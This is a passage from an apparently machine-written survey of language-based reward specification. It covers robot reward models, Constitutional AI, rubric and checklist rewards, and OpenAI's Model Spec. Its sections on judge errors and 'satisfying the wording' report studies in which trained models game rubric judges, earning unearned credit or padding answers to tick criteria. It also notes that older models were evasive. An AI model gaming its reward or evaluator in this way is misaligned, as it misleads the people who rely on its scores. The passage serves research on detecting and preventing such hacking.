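| Eureka | None for the reward | Simulator code, task metric |
| EARS | None for the reward | List of measurable quantities |
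| RoboCLIP | No robot demonstrations; videos of people | Captions for those videos |
| RoboReward | Most of 45,072 examples | Human progress scores, altered instructions |
| Large Reward Models | Recordings from 24 sources | Task descriptions, order of frames |
| Dream2Reward | Successful recordings by people and robots | Task descriptions |

About 37,700 of RoboReward's training examples came from a smaller number of demonstrations, because the researchers could make several examples from one video. Fu and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations for a few kinds of errand in simulated houses, while RoboReward covers many tasks and 14 types of robot. Each RoboReward demonstration therefore supports far more uses, and most of the demonstrations already existed for other purposes.

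The systems that write code or label preferences don't need demonstrations because someone has already described the world in variables. Systems that work from video don't need those variables, but the more successful ones learned to recognize success from recordings of people doing similar tasks or steering robots through them. Users of these systems can describe a task instead of demonstrating it because other people have already provided demonstrations. If a task looks unlike anything in those recordings, someone may still have to demonstrate it or judge the robot's attempts.

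## Training chat models against written principles and rubrics

A chat model's behaviour is already text, so its reward model doesn't have to connect words to camera images, as a robot's does. A language model can read the user's request and the answer, then judge how well the answer meets a written standard. This has made training chat models the largest practical use of language as reward specification. Developers previously trained them mostly on people's preference comparisons.

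### From a principle to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced part of this human feedback with 16 written principles. They began with a model that human comparisons had made helpful, even toward people with harmful requests. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times over. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies, along with ordinary helpful ones. Reinforcement learning then took four steps:

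1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. Another language model reads both answers and one of the principles, and chooses between the answers as in a multiple-choice test. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. If it gives answer A a probability of 0.8, the label is 0.8 instead of a plain vote for A.
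4. A reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, learns from these labels, and the chat model trains on its scores.

This is ordinary preference training except for the source of the labels. Language produces the comparisons rather than replacing them, as in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' later work on insulin and traffic.

The principles replaced all human labels for harmlessness. The language model made 182,831 comparisons, which would have taken people about 1,500 hours at half a minute each. The researchers still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues remark that 16 principles contain very little information. The models had already learned most of what they needed to know, such as what people consider polite, from text and human feedback.

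In 2022, crowd workers judged the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The new models also explained their objections, whereas the older ones often refused to engage. But the test favoured the new method, because the crowd workers who provided the older labels had instructions that tended to reward evasive answers, while those who judged the final models had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question. The mismatch does illustrate an advantage of written principles, since the researchers could rewrite a sentence when they changed their minds about evasiveness, while the old human labels still rewarded it.

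Models trained too much became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, though they judged it only by reading the answers.

### Scoring an answer item by item

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually written for one particular prompt. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the basic formula is

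r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven items to two invented answers, one that recommends the full 780 mEq and one that recommends 150 without showing any calculation.

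| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Cautious dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |

Each answer meets criteria worth 1.7 out of 3.4, so both get a reward of 0.5, although the first could harm the patient. The other three items would probably give them different scores, since one concerns the danger of overcorrection. Still, in a weighted sum, smaller merits can offset a serious mistake. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by giving the judge the whole rubric and having it rate the answer from 1 to 10, so that the judge decides how to weigh the criteria.

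A rubric gives more detail than a comparison. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a choice between two answers doesn't show which parts of either are right. Seven yes-or-no verdicts from a rubric can carry up to seven bits, while a choice between two answers carries at most one. Combining the verdicts into a single reward discards much of this detail, but a developer can still read them to see what went wrong.

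### Rubrics against example answers

For a chat model, the equivalent of a demonstration is an expert's example answer. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of using such answers and rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria, and tested the resulting models on another 1,000.

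| Training input | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to copy | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9 |

Rubrics did far better than copying, but simply having a judge rate each attempt against a reference answer closed 11.3 points of the 15.5-point gap between the first and last rows. A reference answer was apparently much more useful as a standard for scoring than as a text to imitate. The best rubrics also came from reference answers, so they still relied on a person or a stronger model having shown what a good answer looks like. The test also grades answers with rubrics, which favours models trained on them.

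The weights mattered less than one might expect from the worked example. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 percent.

A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many written criteria are enough to improve a model. *Autorubric* trained a model on about 320 prompts, with an average of about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. On 81 other prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. But the average training score began to fall after the third pass through the data. The experiment also didn't test training on comparisons or example answers as an alternative.

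### Checklists against preference-trained reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested rubrics against reward models trained on preferences. They took 130,000 requests people had sent to chatbots and had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a checklist for each by looking at answers of varying quality and listing the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored two answers from a smaller model on every item, from 0 to 100. If a short program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the large model's score.

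The researchers kept the 40 percent of answer pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, marked the answer with the higher weighted average score as preferred, and trained the smaller model on these preferences. For comparison, they used two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the better answer. They also tried using the large model as a judge without a checklist, and training the smaller model to copy the large model's answers.

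The first two benchmarks in the table measure how well a model follows detailed requests, and the other two measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Example answers | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
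| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists improved the model on all four benchmarks and on a fifth, IFEval, where both reward models made it slightly worse. But the paper's title overstates the result, because Skywork did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval and a little better on Arena-Hard. Checklists led most clearly on tests of whether an answer meets a list of stated requirements, which is what they trained the model to do. When the starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions, training on example answers did better than checklists on FollowBench (55.8 against 51.7).

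Comparing the judge's results with and without a checklist is more informative, because the same large model did the scoring both times. On InFoBench, breaking the request into checklist items changed a 2-point loss into a 6-point gain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also got better results from a description by having a model answer many small questions about it.

Skywork and ArmoRM predicted which answer people prefer better than checklists did in most categories of another benchmark, RewardBench. On safety questions, Skywork was right 93 percent of the time and checklists 71 percent. Again, a more accurate reward model didn't reliably train a better agent. We can't tell from the study how much human input each method needs, because it used existing reward models and didn't count the preferences used to train them. Checklists needed no new human labels, but scoring all the answers took about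 four days on eight high-end processors.

Other systems use human comparisons to improve the written criteria. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with principles written by experts, has a language model propose edits, and keeps those that make a judge agree more often with people's choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. Training a reward model from scratch typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, according to Bai and colleagues. Far fewer may be enough when the labels are used only to choose between wordings, because the judge can already interpret the text. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) goes further and trains both the rubric writer and the judge on preference pairs.

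### When the judge misreads a criterion

A clear criterion doesn't help if the judge applies it wrongly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they used a panel of three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

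With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the newly credited medical criteria at first and 65 percent by the end. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. In both subjects, the model was learning to get credit it didn't deserve. With the stronger judge, the share didn't rise and stayed between 15 and 28 percent across the two subjects.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In a third of the cases, a criterion had two parts and the answer met only one, for example by naming the bicarbonate formula without applying it. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. Splitting two-part criteria into separate items might prevent some of the first kind of mistake, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

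These findings are relevant to Gunjal and colleagues' results because they used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to evaluate them. The models trained on its scores could learn to exploit its mistakes, unlike the model that copied expert answers, so their advantage over copying may be partly spurious. It is unlikely to be entirely spurious, because on HealthBench the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge improved at first and later lost only a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with a strong judge kept improving.

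A better judge therefore helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, and it costs more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training takes effect, the two probabilities move closer together. Under the weak judge, they stopped converging at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving, although the judge's own scores kept rising.

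In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to observe when a model begins to exploit them.

### Satisfying the wording

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Under the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' model scored higher on its rubrics. But other strong models preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without a rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

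The rubrics probably encouraged this. Most of the gains were on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. None of the criteria in these datasets had a negative weight, so nothing directly penalised an extra false claim. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the judges without rubrics can also be wrong.

Viswanathan and colleagues met a similar problem early on. Some of their models wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, and these overviews satisfied many checklist items. They added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

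A faulty written rubric is easier to repair than a faulty reward model trained on comparisons, which may require new labels, but someone has to notice the fault first. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that a model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes any particular rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* takes a complementary approach, repairing faulty rubrics before training begins.

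Reward models trained on human comparisons have the same weakness. Gunjal and colleagues note that these models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. With written criteria, people can at least look for the weakness by reading them.

### Where written rules run out

The author of a rubric can read the prompt first, but a company that sets standards for every conversation has to write them without knowing what people will ask. OpenAI publishes its standards as the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave but isn't itself a reward function. OpenAI originally intended it as guidance for the researchers and AI trainers who provide human feedback, and planned to explore how far models could learn from the text directly.

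Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec included advice on length limits, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes default formatting guidance that ranged from bullet points to code snippets. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the Spec around five values and retired most of the detailed style guidance. The values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it reorganised the Spec because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

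The new text acknowledges that judgement can go wrong as well. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases their writers didn't anticipate, and that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model should instead raise what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

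OpenAI's experience supports the objection that detailed rules can't cover everything, but the company hasn't given up on them. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. It still consists of rules of action, and the firmest limits haven't changed. The detail OpenAI removed was mostly about style, which should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and its announcement is based on the company's judgement, not on an experiment comparing rules with values.

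Moving from rules to values is a little like moving from instructions to descriptions in the mushroom game, where descriptions were more useful in situations the speaker couldn't foresee. But the descriptions in that game gave exact numbers, and OpenAI's values have no weights. Mowshowitz points out that the values often conflict, and that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The trade-offs still have to come from better examples, people's comparisons or the model's own judgement.

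### Who writes the principles and rubrics

Anthropic's researchers say they chose the 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they recommended that a larger group of stakeholders develop future principles. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, and developers and users direct the models within its limits. Experts wrote the initial principles for Jia and colleagues' system, and language models wrote most of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics and all of Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists.

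The best evidence for Roy's claim about people without a technical background comes from HealthBench, where physicians wrote the grading criteria. A model trained with their criteria did about as well as one trained with the best machine-written rubrics, and writing the criteria required medical knowledge but not programming. But physicians are experts in the task, and HealthBench's developers asked them specifically for grading criteria, so the result doesn't show whether patients could write equally useful ones.

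Viswanathan and colleagues' method required the least from ordinary people, who only had to send a chatbot a request. A language model wrote checklists of what would count as a good answer, and the people who made the requests never saw them or had a chance to correct them.

Written standards may be more useful for checking a reward than for specifying one. Bai and colleagues observe that nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarise their combined effect. A list of 16 principles is short enough for anyone to read and dispute, although changing a principle still requires access to the training process.
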